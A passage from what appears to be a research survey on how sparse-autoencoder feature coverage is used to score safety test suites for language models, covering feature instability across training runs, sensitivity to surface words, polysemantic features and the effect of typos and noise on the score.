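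The count omits any feature that no anchor text activates, as well as any that GPT-4o-mini wrongly labels irrelevant. Human judges confirmed 84% to 86% of the features it had labeled relevant but did not examine the ones it had rejected, so the number of useful features it discarded is unknown. Results also depend on which model the features come from. A classifier built on Qwen2-7B did 1.6 to 5.1 points better with data aimed at LLaMA's features than with data aimed at Qwen's own.

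### How well features match meanings

Training an autoencoder twice on the same data can produce different sets of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and found features in one with no counterpart in the other. Many of these features were easy to interpret, so a single training run evidently misses real concepts. Retraining the autoencoder could therefore change a suite's coverage even if the model and the suite stay the same.

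*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that reappear across training runs are more likely to describe phrases and broader meanings, while those that don't are more likely to respond to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. Counting only features that several runs share might therefore make the score reflect meaning more closely, but it would require training several autoencoders.

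Even a feature with a convincing description may respond to surface cues. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the words that activated each feature most into text without reasoning. Depending on the model and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the supposed reasoning features. For the remaining features, a language model wrote paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept the meaning but suppressed the feature.

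A tester could therefore raise the coverage score by scattering a few words through old texts, and rewording a text could raise or lower it. Li and colleagues take the highest activation at any token, which makes the score especially sensitive to single words. Their relevance filter may remove the crudest cases, such as the "According" feature, but a feature for theft could still respond to "steal" in a harmless sentence about baseball.

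The opposite problem arises when one feature responds to several concepts. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) shows a feature that responds to fish-spawning areas, alimony payments and alarm clocks. Once a test suite contains a text about alarm clocks, adding one about alimony does not increase coverage of that feature.

### Noise and meaningless text

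Neither Wei and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report coverage for random or meaningless text. The irrelevant prompts in the RACC experiments are well-formed instructions, so they test whether unrelated content affects the score, not whether noise does.

The closest evidence is from *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), where random typos in short stories raised the average number of distinct autoencoder features per text almost in proportion to the typo rate. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos also activated many additional features while the model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell. A tester who counted active features would therefore record injected noise as new concepts. As with random pixels, though, these figures are averages for single texts and don't measure the combined coverage of many texts.

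The extra features may be mostly unstable ones that respond to word fragments, since a typo often breaks a word into unusual pieces. If so, a filter for relevance or stability would remove much of the effect, unless typos also activate features for theft or violence.

RACC may be better protected because it uses only 64 directions, while a hidden state in a model of this size has about 4,096 numbers. A disturbance in a random direction would on average have only 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of its squared length in those 64 directions. But misspelled or shuffled text does not disturb a hidden state in random directions, and a scrambled request about weapons may still activate the direction for weapons. Whether that activation should count depends on whether the model can still interpret the request, which a tester can check by reading its reply.
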